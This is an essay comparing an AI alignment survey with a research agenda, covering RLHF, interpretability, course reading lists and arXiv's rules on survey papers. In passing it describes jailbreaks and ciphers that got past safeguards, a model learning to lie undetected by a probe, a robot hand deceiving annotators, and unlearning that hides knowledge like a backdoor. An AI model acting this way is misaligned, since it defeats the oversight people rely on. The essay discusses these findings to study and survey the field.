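The survey by Ji and colleagues and the agenda by Anwar and colleagues overlap enough to compare on two subjects, training from human feedback and interpretability. They are also about the same age, since the journal version of the agenda came out in September 2024, seven months after the survey's fourth version. But the survey's chapter on feedback covers every kind, including feedback for robots and game-playing agents, while the corresponding part of the agenda is about making a pretrained language model safe through fine-tuning, which means training it further.

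### Training from human feedback

A programmer could build much of an RLHF system from the survey. Ji and colleagues go through the strengths and weaknesses of each type of feedback, then write out the mathematics of each stage. Their reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between the answers' scores:

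P(person prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. A one-point lead gives answer 1 a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. For the final stage they give the full quantity that training maximises, averaged over many prompts and passages:

r − β log(π / π_SFT) + η log π_text.

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the answer's current probability, and π_SFT is its probability before reinforcement learning began. An answer that has become three times as likely gets a penalty of about 1.1β. The last term rewards the model for still predicting its original pretraining text well, which helps it keep its general abilities.

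Anwar and colleagues don't explain any of this. They assume that readers know how fine-tuning works and ask what it does to a model. Their challenge on evaluation mentions Bradley-Terry, but only to ask whether researchers can find a better model of how people form preferences. A better model might be useful because Bradley-Terry can hide disagreement. If half the annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and the other half always prefer the longer one, Bradley-Terry gives both answers equal scores, as it would if every annotator had chosen at random.

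The two papers also raise different doubts about RLHF. Ji and colleagues mostly list practical drawbacks, saying that RLHF is complicated to implement, hard to tune, and needs a lot of data and computing power. They then describe alternatives, such as generating several answers to each prompt and training the model on the one that the reward model scores highest. They write that RLHF has been "proven effective" for aligning language models with people's preferences, but they also report that fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can make it less safe, and they ask how developers could prevent this.

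Anwar and colleagues' main doubt is whether safety fine-tuning changes a model deeply enough. Users can get round it with a jailbreak, and a small amount of further training on adversarial examples can undo it. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining. In one study they cite, fine-tuning changed the model's predictions for only a very small fraction of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly ones related to conversational style and safety disclaimers. Another study found that fine-tuning sometimes adds new capabilities, which a thin wrapper wouldn't explain.

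The two groups cite many of the same papers but use them for different purposes. In 2021, Wu and colleagues made it easier for people to supervise an AI system that summarised whole books by splitting each book into a tree of smaller summarising tasks. Ji and colleagues treat the experiment as a sign that AI assistance can extend human oversight to tasks that people can't easily judge. Anwar and colleagues ask whether the method would work for anything other than books, and expect most real tasks won't divide so cleanly.

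Some of the best research questions in the survey appear as assumptions, which Ji and colleagues state for each scalable oversight proposal. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the method depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people judge the next, more capable system, which depends on results being easier to judge than to produce. Ji and colleagues note that the assumption behind debate can fail, for instance when the judge can't follow the specialised concepts involved. A reader could design an experiment to find out how often that happens, but the survey doesn't provide a design.

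The agenda gives more help with this. One of its eight questions on fine-tuning is whether compressing a model removes harmful capabilities that the developer doesn't know about. The question is based on the observation that GPT-4 Turbo, which Anwar and colleagues describe as a compressed version of GPT-4, was considerably worse at reading the ciphers attackers had used to get past GPT-4's safeguards. A student could compress an open model in several ways and record which skills disappear first.

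### Which flaws of RLHF can RLHF fix?

Both groups refer readers to Casper and colleagues, who wrote the main hybrid of survey and agenda on this subject, for a fuller account of RLHF's problems. Casper and colleagues sort the problems by the method's three steps and add a fourth group for those that come from training the reward model and the language model together. They briefly describe the evidence for each problem and give it one of two labels.

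The labels are "tractable", for problems that better methodology could fix within RLHF, and "fundamental", for those that RLHF can't fully solve. In their view, developers who face a fundamental problem should either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. (The sentence in the preprint that explains this lacks a "not", so it appears to mean the opposite.)

Two of their examples show the difference between tractable and fundamental problems. In one experiment, annotators used flat images to judge whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for the object, because the annotators couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable, and a second camera angle would probably have helped. In the other example, people who used an AI system to write code missed security flaws it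 had introduced. They could in principle have found the flaws with enough research and effort, so giving them more information wouldn't have been enough. Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental, because people judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and plenty of time.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" lists nine problems under evaluators' goals, the difficulty of oversight and data quality. It classes six as tractable and three as fundamental, but describes the distinction as soft. For example, it classes careless mistakes as tractable even though nobody will ever eliminate them.

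The boundary also depends on what counts as RLHF. Suppose an AI critic points out possible security flaws before the annotator chooses between two programs. The procedure still has all three steps of RLHF, so it fits the definition Casper and colleagues use. If the critic worked well enough, a fundamental problem would turn out to have a solution within RLHF. They could reply that the annotator would then be trusting the critic, and somebody would have to check its work too.

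The hybrid works as a survey of RLHF's flaws and includes a short formal description of the method, but it is less complete as an agenda. Its labels indicate where to look for a solution, and the text mentions some gaps that could almost serve as research projects as written. In 2023, for example, nobody had published research on how the wording of annotators' instructions affects the trained model. A researcher could give two groups of annotators different instructions, train a model on each group's choices, and compare the results. But unlike Anwar and colleagues, Casper and colleagues don't turn their problems into a list of questions, and they cover one method, while the other two documents cover most of a field.

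### Interpretability

The survey and the agenda are closer on interpretability, mainly because Ji and colleagues are more critical here. They still spend most of the section explaining tools. Three of these come up often:

- Probing: researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to see whether it contains some piece of information, such as where a place is or when an event happened.
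- Patching: they run the model on two inputs, copy part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.
- Circuit analysis: they look for a sub-network that does a particular job. The largest attempt on a language model's natural behaviour that Ji and colleagues report found 28 components in GPT-2 Small, an early model, that work out who is receiving something in a sentence.

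They acknowledge the limits of probing and circuit analysis. A probe can show that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it. Probing also requires a dataset that contains what the researcher is looking for, so it can't find a tendency that nobody has examples of. Researchers have found most circuits in toy models or on toy tasks.

Anwar and colleagues devote their section to eleven difficulties, four of which affect every interpretability method. One is that a model may not use human concepts. Researchers studying AlphaZero, a game-playing system, extracted chess concepts that don't appear in human games and taught them to expert players. The players could understand the concepts but struggled to learn those that conflicted strongly with their beliefs about good play. The extraction method seems to work only for AlphaZero, so the agenda includes the question of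 how to find a general one.

Another of the four difficulties arises when developers use an interpretability tool to train a model as well as to examine it. If they penalise a model whenever a lie detector flags its internal activity, the model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Ji and colleagues describe tools that both monitor and manipulate a model's internal activity, but they don't discuss this risk in their section on interpretability.

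The two groups also treat a shared citation differently, and the difference matters more here than it did for book summaries. Ji and colleagues write that interpretability techniques help to detect deception, and cite a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues. Anwar and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of probing, then cite two 2023 papers suggesting that such probes sometimes pick up accidental features of their training data. Someone who relied on the survey's section could adopt the technique without learning that anyone had criticised it. The critical papers were available before the survey's fourth version, so the omission counts against the survey.

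A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to separate a model's internal activity into individual concepts. Ji and colleagues consider it a promising direction. Anwar and colleagues agree that it finds more interpretable features, but warn that it can be orders of magnitude larger than the language model it is meant to explain.

The two differ most in how much they cover the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Ji and colleagues mention it in a single sentence, as a possible form of self-explanation. Anwar and colleagues give it two of their eleven subsections and about a third of their 17 questions on interpretability. In one experiment they describe, a user's prompt suggested a wrong answer, and models often accepted it and wrote plausible reasoning in its favour without mentioning the suggestion. One of their questions is whether RLHF makes this worse, since annotators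 reward explanations they like.

A newcomer who had read the survey could choose a suitable tool, such as patching rather than probing to find out whether a model uses a piece of information. Reading the agenda as well would make them better at criticising the result and give them several questions to work on. Each document is more useful when read with the other. For example, someone probably couldn't answer the agenda's question about automating the search for circuits without first learning, from a survey or elsewhere, how people find them by hand.

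### Six statements, more than two years later

The table shows how one statement about training and two about interpretability from each document have aged. Each statement had to be specific enough for later results to bear on it, and its point had to be covered by work published in 2025 or 2026, which favours popular subjects. Three of the six statements concern individual neurons, the small units in a network whose activity varies with the input, because much of the recent work does. The table classes each statement as still true, solved, overtaken, or replaced by a different question.

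| Statement, paraphrased | Source | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition makes it implausible to analyse models neuron by neuron | Ji and colleagues | Overtaken, though researchers dispute how far |
| It is difficult to build a reliable test of interpretability methods | Ji and colleagues | Still true |
| Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data seem safe | Ji and colleagues | Still true |
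| Descriptions of neurons by a language model are often wrong or ambiguous | Anwar and colleagues | Partly overtaken |
| Researchers need to find the causes of superposition and of neurons that respond to unrelated things | Anwar and colleagues | Replaced by a different question, if recent work is right |
| Methods for making a model forget can leave the knowledge in place | Anwar and colleagues | Still true |

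None of the six counts as solved. The table has only three statements from each document, chosen by judgement, so it can't show whether surveys or agendas age better.

#### Can people understand single neurons?

Researchers noticed years ago that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If that is right, reading neurons one at a time is unlikely to work, as Ji and colleagues say in the heading "Superposition makes the analysis at neuron level implausible".

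In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced superposition with the example of a network that seemed to spread a car concept across dog neurons. Ji and colleagues cite that paper, among others, for superposition. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads the combination of dog neurons, so the car concept wasn't hidden there.

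Cammarata also retrained the image model behind much of the early work, keeping its size and training data but making ordinary improvements to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of those in the retrained model were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep networks learn better, so the result also counts against the trade-off between interpretability and performance that Ji and colleagues describe as a general belief.

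A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign is a "pole". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for "one thing".

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide better evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model activates both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes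 the word "John" more likely. Earlier researchers could therefore have been right that neurons respond to unrelated inputs but wrong to conclude that neurons make no sense.

Critics have pointed out that a model can be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are meaningful. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that few of one model's neurons are needed at any moment. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model that were in use raised its prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed was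 about twenty times as high in the largest, because it has many more neurons in total.

This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have one function, but it means that explaining a single prediction takes more reading as models grow. Ji and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues had both worried about scale. Another forum author, testingthewaters (2026), notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques apply to models with non-public architectures, though some of the work probably carries over.

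"Implausible" is now too strong. Researchers can learn something by analysing neurons, though they are still some way from understanding a whole language model.

#### Describing neurons, and explaining why they looked messy

In 2023 OpenAI researchers, including Cammarata, had GPT-4 write a description of what each neuron in a smaller model responds to. Anwar and colleagues cite a later test that found the descriptions had high error rates and didn't faithfully explain the model's behaviour. Cammarata says the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most lenient measure.

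By November 2026, Tigges and colleagues were using AI agents to write the descriptions, and found that neurons have short descriptions that help predict when they will be active. Much of the earlier complaint is therefore out of date, but not every automated description is good enough. Shone and Dunlap quote one for their "John" neuron, written with an older tool, that doesn't mention John because the tool describes only when the neuron is active, not what it adds to the output.

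In the agenda, Anwar and colleagues asked whether researchers could fully determine why superposition happens and why neurons respond to unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, the first question loses most of its interest, and the second has a fairly ordinary answer, which is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated things. The next question about a neuron would then be how it grew or what it contributes, rather than how to untangle it.

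Anwar and colleagues had allowed for this by listing superposition as one of several possible causes. Their wording has aged better than the survey's heading. The comparison is a little unfair to the survey, however, because later experiments can't contradict a question the way they can an assertion, though they can make it less interesting.

#### Testing the tools

The survey's statement about testing has held up well. Ji and colleagues argue that researchers struggle to check an explanation of a network because they don't know the network's real inner logic beforehand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how badly this checking can go wrong. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found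 brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance.

Méloux and colleagues point to work in which interpretability methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose that researchers test every explanation against a specific alternative and report how uncertain it is. Anwar and colleagues had already complained that several popular methods turned out to be no better than random baselines.

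This objection also applies to the neuron studies, since people are good at finding a theme in any list of examples. Tigges and colleagues compare against random directions in the model's internal activity, which is roughly the right kind of control. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would be a closer match to the salmon.

#### Does training change what a model knows?

Both statements about training have held up, though the evidence comes from a single study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The training had lowered the models' scores on a test of that knowledge, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seem to work somewhat like a backdoor, with the forbidden subject triggering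 a different response while the facts remain in the model.

Anwar and colleagues had asked whether such methods could remove knowledge precisely, and listed requirements for success, including resistance to jailbreaks and retraining. A low test score alone does not show either kind of resistance. The result covers only one area of knowledge in open models, so a method may still work for other areas or other models.

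The survey's warning about apparently safe data has, if anything, become more relevant. Shone and Dunlap also studied models with "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Researchers had created these models on purpose, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining, and that examining neurons helps an auditor discover behaviour that the training has hidden. The reuse fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on existing capabilities, but it doesn't show that the changes are shallow. Helping auditors find hidden behaviour also doesn't answer Ji and colleagues' question of how to keep a model safe through further training.

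#### What the authors expected

The survey's framework for interpretability has so far dated less quickly than Ji and colleagues feared. They divide the field into making models easier to understand by design and explaining models after training, and the new work on neurons fits under one or the other. A specific technical claim did date. Casper and colleagues had predicted that later developments would supersede particular claims in their own paper, and urged researchers and policymakers to invest in the work anyway.

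One difficulty Anwar and colleagues raised is that interpreting every feature of a large model takes too much labour. They suggested that researchers might concentrate on the features that matter for alignment failures. Shone and Dunlap did something similar, picking out neurons related to harmful text and using them as detectors with no extra training. The neurons generally outperformed keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

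## Which kind do newcomers use?

Ji and colleagues wrote their survey partly for beginners, and Krueger and Anwar had a first-year PhD student in mind for the agenda. The best evidence of what newcomers actually read is what introductory courses assign, and it suggests that most start with explainers and single studies rather than surveys or agendas. They tend to encounter agendas when they have to choose a project.

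### What introductory courses assign

Three courses publish enough of their reading lists to count:

- BlueDot Impact runs free online courses and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. On the page for its 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, it calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field".
- MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). According to MAIA's *Get Involved* page, this is the main way people join the group.
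- Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) to graduate students.

The table includes only required items, and a blog summary of a study counts as the study itself. "Other overviews" are broad documents about risks or one company's plans. The classification is based mostly on titles, and two BlueDot items could go in either of the last two columns.

| Course | Required items | Surveys of alignment methods | Agendas | Other overviews | Textbooks | Single studies | Explainers, essays, forum posts, videos and advice |
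|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2026 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7–9 | 23–25 |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The BlueDot figures cover nine lessons: one from *Unit 1*, three from *Unit 2*, one from *Unit 3*, two from *Unit 4* and two from *Unit 6*. BlueDot doesn't date its lists, but another *Unit 3* lesson includes documents about AI models from 2026. BlueDot has also published the units in a different order, so the lessons may come from more than one version. The MAIA figures cover *Week 2*, *Week 3* and *Week 4*, and the Harvard figures cover two weeks with reading marked to be done before class.

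None of the 57 items is a survey of alignment methods. Neither Ji and colleagues' survey nor Anwar and colleagues' agenda appears on any of these lists, even as optional reading.

The one required agenda is *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, by researchers at Anthropic. The same lesson in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* also requires *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which Google DeepMind researchers explain how their company plans to avoid severe harm. These two are the closest of the required items to an overview of technical research, and both come from AI companies, whose agendas Anwar and colleagues had complained about. The lesson allows 25 minutes for these two documents and a third item, so students presumably read extracts.

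Limited time probably explains much of why introductory courses favor short readings over long surveys. MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, and a sixty-page survey is too long to read in one. BlueDot Impact allows 35 minutes for three short pieces on RLHF, one of them about the method's problems. Casper and colleagues cover those problems far more thoroughly, but MAIA lists their paper only as recommended reading. A single study also suits a discussion group because members can debate whether the experiment supports its conclusion.

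University students with more time still start from individual papers. Stanford's autumn 2025 AI safety course used mainly research papers as readings. For their final projects, students had to find related work beyond the reading list, and the course page suggested following a paper's references or looking up who had cited it. A survey could have saved them some of that work. Students could also write a small survey themselves, since the course allowed literature reviews as projects.

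In 2024 newcomers seemed to need surveys badly. The teacher of a university alignment course wrote in *About This Course* that many of the field's founding ideas were on websites, in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), itself a review, noted that the most accessible introductions to its subject were blog posts and lists.

Textbooks and other courses now meet some of this need. The Fields Academy page for *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a 2026–27 graduate course, suggests a textbook, another programme's curriculum and lecture notes from three universities. *Self study*, an online directory, includes two textbooks among its courses. One of these textbooks aims to map the whole field, which is close to what Ji and colleagues wanted to offer beginners.

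Similar reading lists are weaker evidence than they look, because course organisers copy from one another. TAISI, a group in Toronto, describes its autumn 2025 curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's. If BlueDot added a survey to its course, students elsewhere might soon read it too.

### Choosing a first project

Agendas are much easier to find once people start looking for a project. The optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* includes the Anthropic recommendations, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, and a call for proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Graduates who continue to BlueDot's Project Sprint get a similar list in *Unit 1: Pick your project*. The paper by Casper and colleagues is optional in that unit, while a landscape review, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, is required.

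The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also points newcomers to lists of problems. Its *Technical AI safety upskilling resources* recommends a list of more than 100 projects and open problems in testing AI models, a list of more than 45 projects in mechanistic interpretability, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each covers one area, and some offer projects instead of broad questions, which suits someone with only a few weeks to spare.

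Many newcomers start practical work by reproducing a study. Applicants to Harvard's AI safety course had to recreate a paper on emergent misalignment, where training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave much more widely. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, admission depended on how well they did this and on their interest and background.

Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who took the course, describe this homework in their notes. Wang, a mathematics student, had become interested in AI safety because AI systems were getting so good at competition problems. According to Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) page, Chooi, Wang and two classmates studied how subliminal learning works for their final project. So Wang went from news about AI to one paper, and then to a question about another recent discovery. An agenda may have helped, but these steps can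 be explained without one.

Some BlueDot projects have a similar starting point. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a reproduction of a study on whether language models will try to persuade people about harmful topics, and an audit and extension of an existing sycophancy test. Another participant built a tool that uses language models to block malicious computer commands. The project titles don't show how participants found their ideas. Someone could have discovered the persuasion study through the required landscape review. A short questionnaire asking participants which document led them to their project would be more informative than any count of reading lists.

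### Read widely or start from a problem?

Experienced people give reasons for using both kinds. In a guide for software engineers, BlueDot Impact recommends starting with a project that takes less than a week, because people learn more by trying than by deliberating for months. A project can show people what they are good at, which they can't learn from an overview. For example, they may find out whether their experience with graphics processors is useful for training models, or whether their experience building AI agents is useful for testing them.

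At MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, alumni reviewers judged that the summer 2023 participants were much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining how the research would make AI safer. In response, the organisers wrote *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* for the following winter. They still expected participants to improve mostly through repeated practice, ideally with feedback from a mentor or peers, but thought that some core literature and discussion would help.

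Krueger and Anwar argue that safety researchers who read widely in the rest of machine learning will do more original and rigorous work, and that the forum's interpretability researchers in particular should learn from past mistakes, such as those made with probes.

Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, written for a strategy fellowship, is more selective. Its author chose readings that explain ideas colleagues regularly use, says the list reflects personal opinions, and encourages readers to consider whether they agree. Fellows quickly learn one organisation's way of thinking, but they depend on the author to notice what it leaves out.

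The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because neither BlueDot nor MATS tells complete beginners to skip the reading. BlueDot wrote its guide for graduates of its course, and the MATS organisers also assumed that participants had completed an introductory course. Newcomers still have to decide how much more to read before trying something, and a short core list followed by a small project would satisfy most of these concerns. A survey is then useful for looking up the methods the project needs.

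### The yearly landscape review

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is the third in a yearly series. Arb Research produced it with funding from Coefficient Giving. The team went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, all posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. They kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links, sorted these by line of research and asked specialists, including Casper, for comments.

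The title is accurate, since the authors say they specialize in almost none of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They want to help new researchers see their options, learn the standard criticisms and find people who know more.

The entry on weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, explains how the research could make AI safer and links to recent papers. It also names three researchers and estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 people work on the subject full time. Ji and colleagues' academic survey covers the same subject, but a reader who wanted to join the work would have to guess from the citations who was still doing it.

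The review also has sections on inactive lines of research and on organisations that published nothing during the year. It estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five AI companies. An index of core problems links 24 lines of research to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the worry that AI systems will resist being shut down or modified. Students looking for a neglected problem could start with this index, though the counts depend on the authors' judgement about which problems each line of research would help solve.

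The review leaves out misuse and policy, among other subjects, and by its own account mostly covers work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. The same students will therefore have trouble finding early ideas in it, as well as many of the sociotechnical questions in Anwar and colleagues' agenda.

The review also contained factual errors. A commenter from AE Studio reported that the entry on its work linked correctly to three papers or posts but gave them invented titles. The entry also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a web address. The commenter suspected a language model was responsible. The authors told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Anyone who finds a paper through the review should open it before citing it.

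Other forum overviews have different uses. The forum author Larks wrote yearly reviews for donors. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a rough classification of topics, and asked for corrections. Both formats are much quicker to update than a journal article.

Newcomers can also ask an AI assistant for an overview. Harvard encourages students to use generative AI as much as they can for studying and exploring concepts, and expects more ambitious projects as a result. This doesn't show how often students use AI in place of a survey. Unlike a survey, an assistant can adjust an explanation to what a student already knows, but the student has to check that the papers it recommends exist.

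### Would a broad agenda spread people out?

Krueger and Anwar hoped that the agenda would draw junior researchers away from mechanistic interpretability, jailbreaking and scalable oversight, which they consider crowded. They reason that nobody knows which research will succeed, so the field should pursue a variety of directions. Their announcement contains no figures, but the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* allows a rough check on what people were publishing after the agenda came out.

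Outside its section on companies, the review gives counts for 74 topics, totaling about 770 entries. Some papers appear under more than one topic.

| Topic | Entries, December 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | 57 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 44 |
| Tests of capabilities | 34 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 33 |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | 12 |
| Debate | 6 |
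| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 4 |
| Defences against data poisoning | 3 |

The four largest topics have more than a fifth of all the entries, and interpretability has about a quarter, which fits the claim about clustering fairly well. Scalable oversight looks less crowded, if debate and weak-to-strong generalisation are good indicators. Krueger and Anwar called data poisoning "highly neglected", and in this review it still was. They also described tracing behaviour to training data as neglected, but it has four times as many entries as data poisoning.

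These numbers can't show whether the agenda changed anything, because they include senior researchers and there is no comparable count from before the agenda. They also depend on how the review divides the field. Splitting red teaming into five topics, for example, would make each one look much less crowded. And a review of AI safety may have missed security researchers' work on data poisoning.

A list of problems may also not be enough to spread newcomers across subjects. At MATS, new researchers work in streams led by mentors, and in summer 2024 the subjects included mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, model testing and governance. If newcomers choose from the subjects mentors offer, some clustering will continue however many other problems they have read about. Recruiting a mentor for a neglected subject might do more. MATS had at least four governance mentors that summer,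 after expanding in that area.

Clustering can also help beginners, because a popular subject has working code, recent results to reproduce and people who can spot mistakes. The argument for variety is about the field as a whole, so it doesn't follow that each new researcher would do better alone on a neglected problem. Krueger and Anwar's case is stronger for people who already have a supervisor.

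Courses may influence these choices more than long documents do. BlueDot's technical AI safety course devotes one of its six units to understanding how AI systems work, and a graduate writes in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the material on mechanistic interpretability changed what they work on. This is only one person's account, and the course also assigns criticism of the subject. Its required reading includes a study on data poisoning, so it could also draw people to a neglected topic.

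BlueDot could test Krueger and Anwar's idea fairly easily by giving a random half of its Project Sprint participants the agenda's website along with the usual reading. It could then compare the range of topics each half chooses and how many people finish, to see whether the agenda leads to more varied projects but fewer finished ones.

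## What do peer reviewers, publishers and citing authors do with each kind?

Many alignment surveys and agendas first appeared as preprints. But on 31 October 2025, the preprint server arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science category now considers surveys and position papers (papers that argue for a point of view) only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them.

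arXiv had been getting hundreds of surveys a month, and language models had made them easy to produce. 404 Media quoted its complaint about papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". By this standard, the trouble with a bad survey is that it has too little of an agenda in it. Wang and colleagues' survey, with its seven numbered challenges, wouldn't have deserved the complaint.

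### Is the rule fair to surveys?

arXiv published no figures on how many surveys were AI-generated, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated them. They had a language model sort computer science papers into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and everything else, then ran detectors of AI-written text on the titles and abstracts. For 2025, a detector called Pangram flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers. On full texts the figures were about 26% and 16%.

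Review papers are more likely than other papers to be AI-generated, but there are far fewer of them. Based on abstracts, Elazar and Antoniak estimate that about 4,800 review papers and 26,800 other papers in 2025 were AI-generated. They conclude that arXiv's rule makes little sense if the aim is to save moderators' time. That conclusion is too strong, because arXiv can't stop taking research papers, and a few thousand fewer surveys would still help.

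Their percentages support a better objection, which is that the rule also holds back reviews that Pangram didn't flag. There were about 1.3 of these for every review with an AI-written abstract, or nearly three on the full-text figures, and all of them must wait until a journal or conference accepts them.

AI-text detectors also seem to mistake the style of review papers for machine writing. A second detector, which relies on the choice of adjectives, flagged 13.1% of review papers from 2020–2022, a period mostly before ChatGPT, but only 1.9% of other papers. Elazar and Antoniak corrected their estimates for this, but a moderator going by instinct might make the same mistake.

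The rule may affect AI safety more than most subjects. Among topics with at least 100 papers in the sample, "safety research" had the highest share of reviews, at 59.7%. But that label also covers work outside AI safety, and a technical alignment survey might be classified under machine learning, where only 5.7% of papers are reviews.

A delay could hurt early-career authors most, since a preprint may be all they have to show for a year's work when they apply for a job. But they were already at a disadvantage when arXiv accepted surveys at its moderators' discretion, because moderators typically chose surveys on subjects of academic interest by researchers they knew. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that papers by established authors usually go through, while those by new authors get a closer look. Peer review is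 slower, but it gives unknown authors a way to get their surveys onto arXiv.

Authors can also post surveys and position papers elsewhere if arXiv won't take them. The Stanford Digital Repository invites such deposits and gives each a permanent identifier. Only Stanford scholars can use it, so it doesn't help students at universities without a similar service.

Long papers pose a different problem because somebody has to review them. Ji and colleagues had posted at least four versions of their sixty-page survey before the journal version came out. Under the current rule, arXiv's readers would have had to wait for the journal's decision, which is a significant delay for a survey whose authors worry about it becoming outdated within a few years.

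### Does the rule cover agendas?

The rule names review articles and position papers, and an agenda could count as either. *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers* (2023) proposed a definition of a position paper that includes a "synthesis" of a field as well as a point of view. It suggested "directions researchers haven't focused on but should" as one subject, which is close to what Krueger and Anwar hoped their agenda would provide.

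A lot may depend on wording. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the first filter uses only the title and abstract, and that a moderator then decides about the papers it flags. An agenda that calls itself a "forward-facing review", as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* does, seems more likely to be flagged than one that presents its questions as a research contribution.

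Papers that combine several kinds of writing are even harder to classify. Elazar and Antoniak point out that one paper can argue for a direction, review the literature behind the argument and report an experiment. Pan and colleagues' survey of training-free methods includes an experiment on more than 1,700 prompts, so a moderator could reasonably call it either a survey or a research paper.

People can agree on the clear cases. Elazar and Antoniak each labelled 200 papers, and their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they chose half the papers for words such as "survey" and half for words such as "experimental", so the test probably contained fewer hybrids than arXiv's moderators see. The rule also gives authors a reason to add a small experiment to a survey, even if the survey doesn't need one.

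### What has happened since

Submissions to arXiv have kept growing, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October, arXiv has therefore restricted how often people can submit in any subject, which it describes as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

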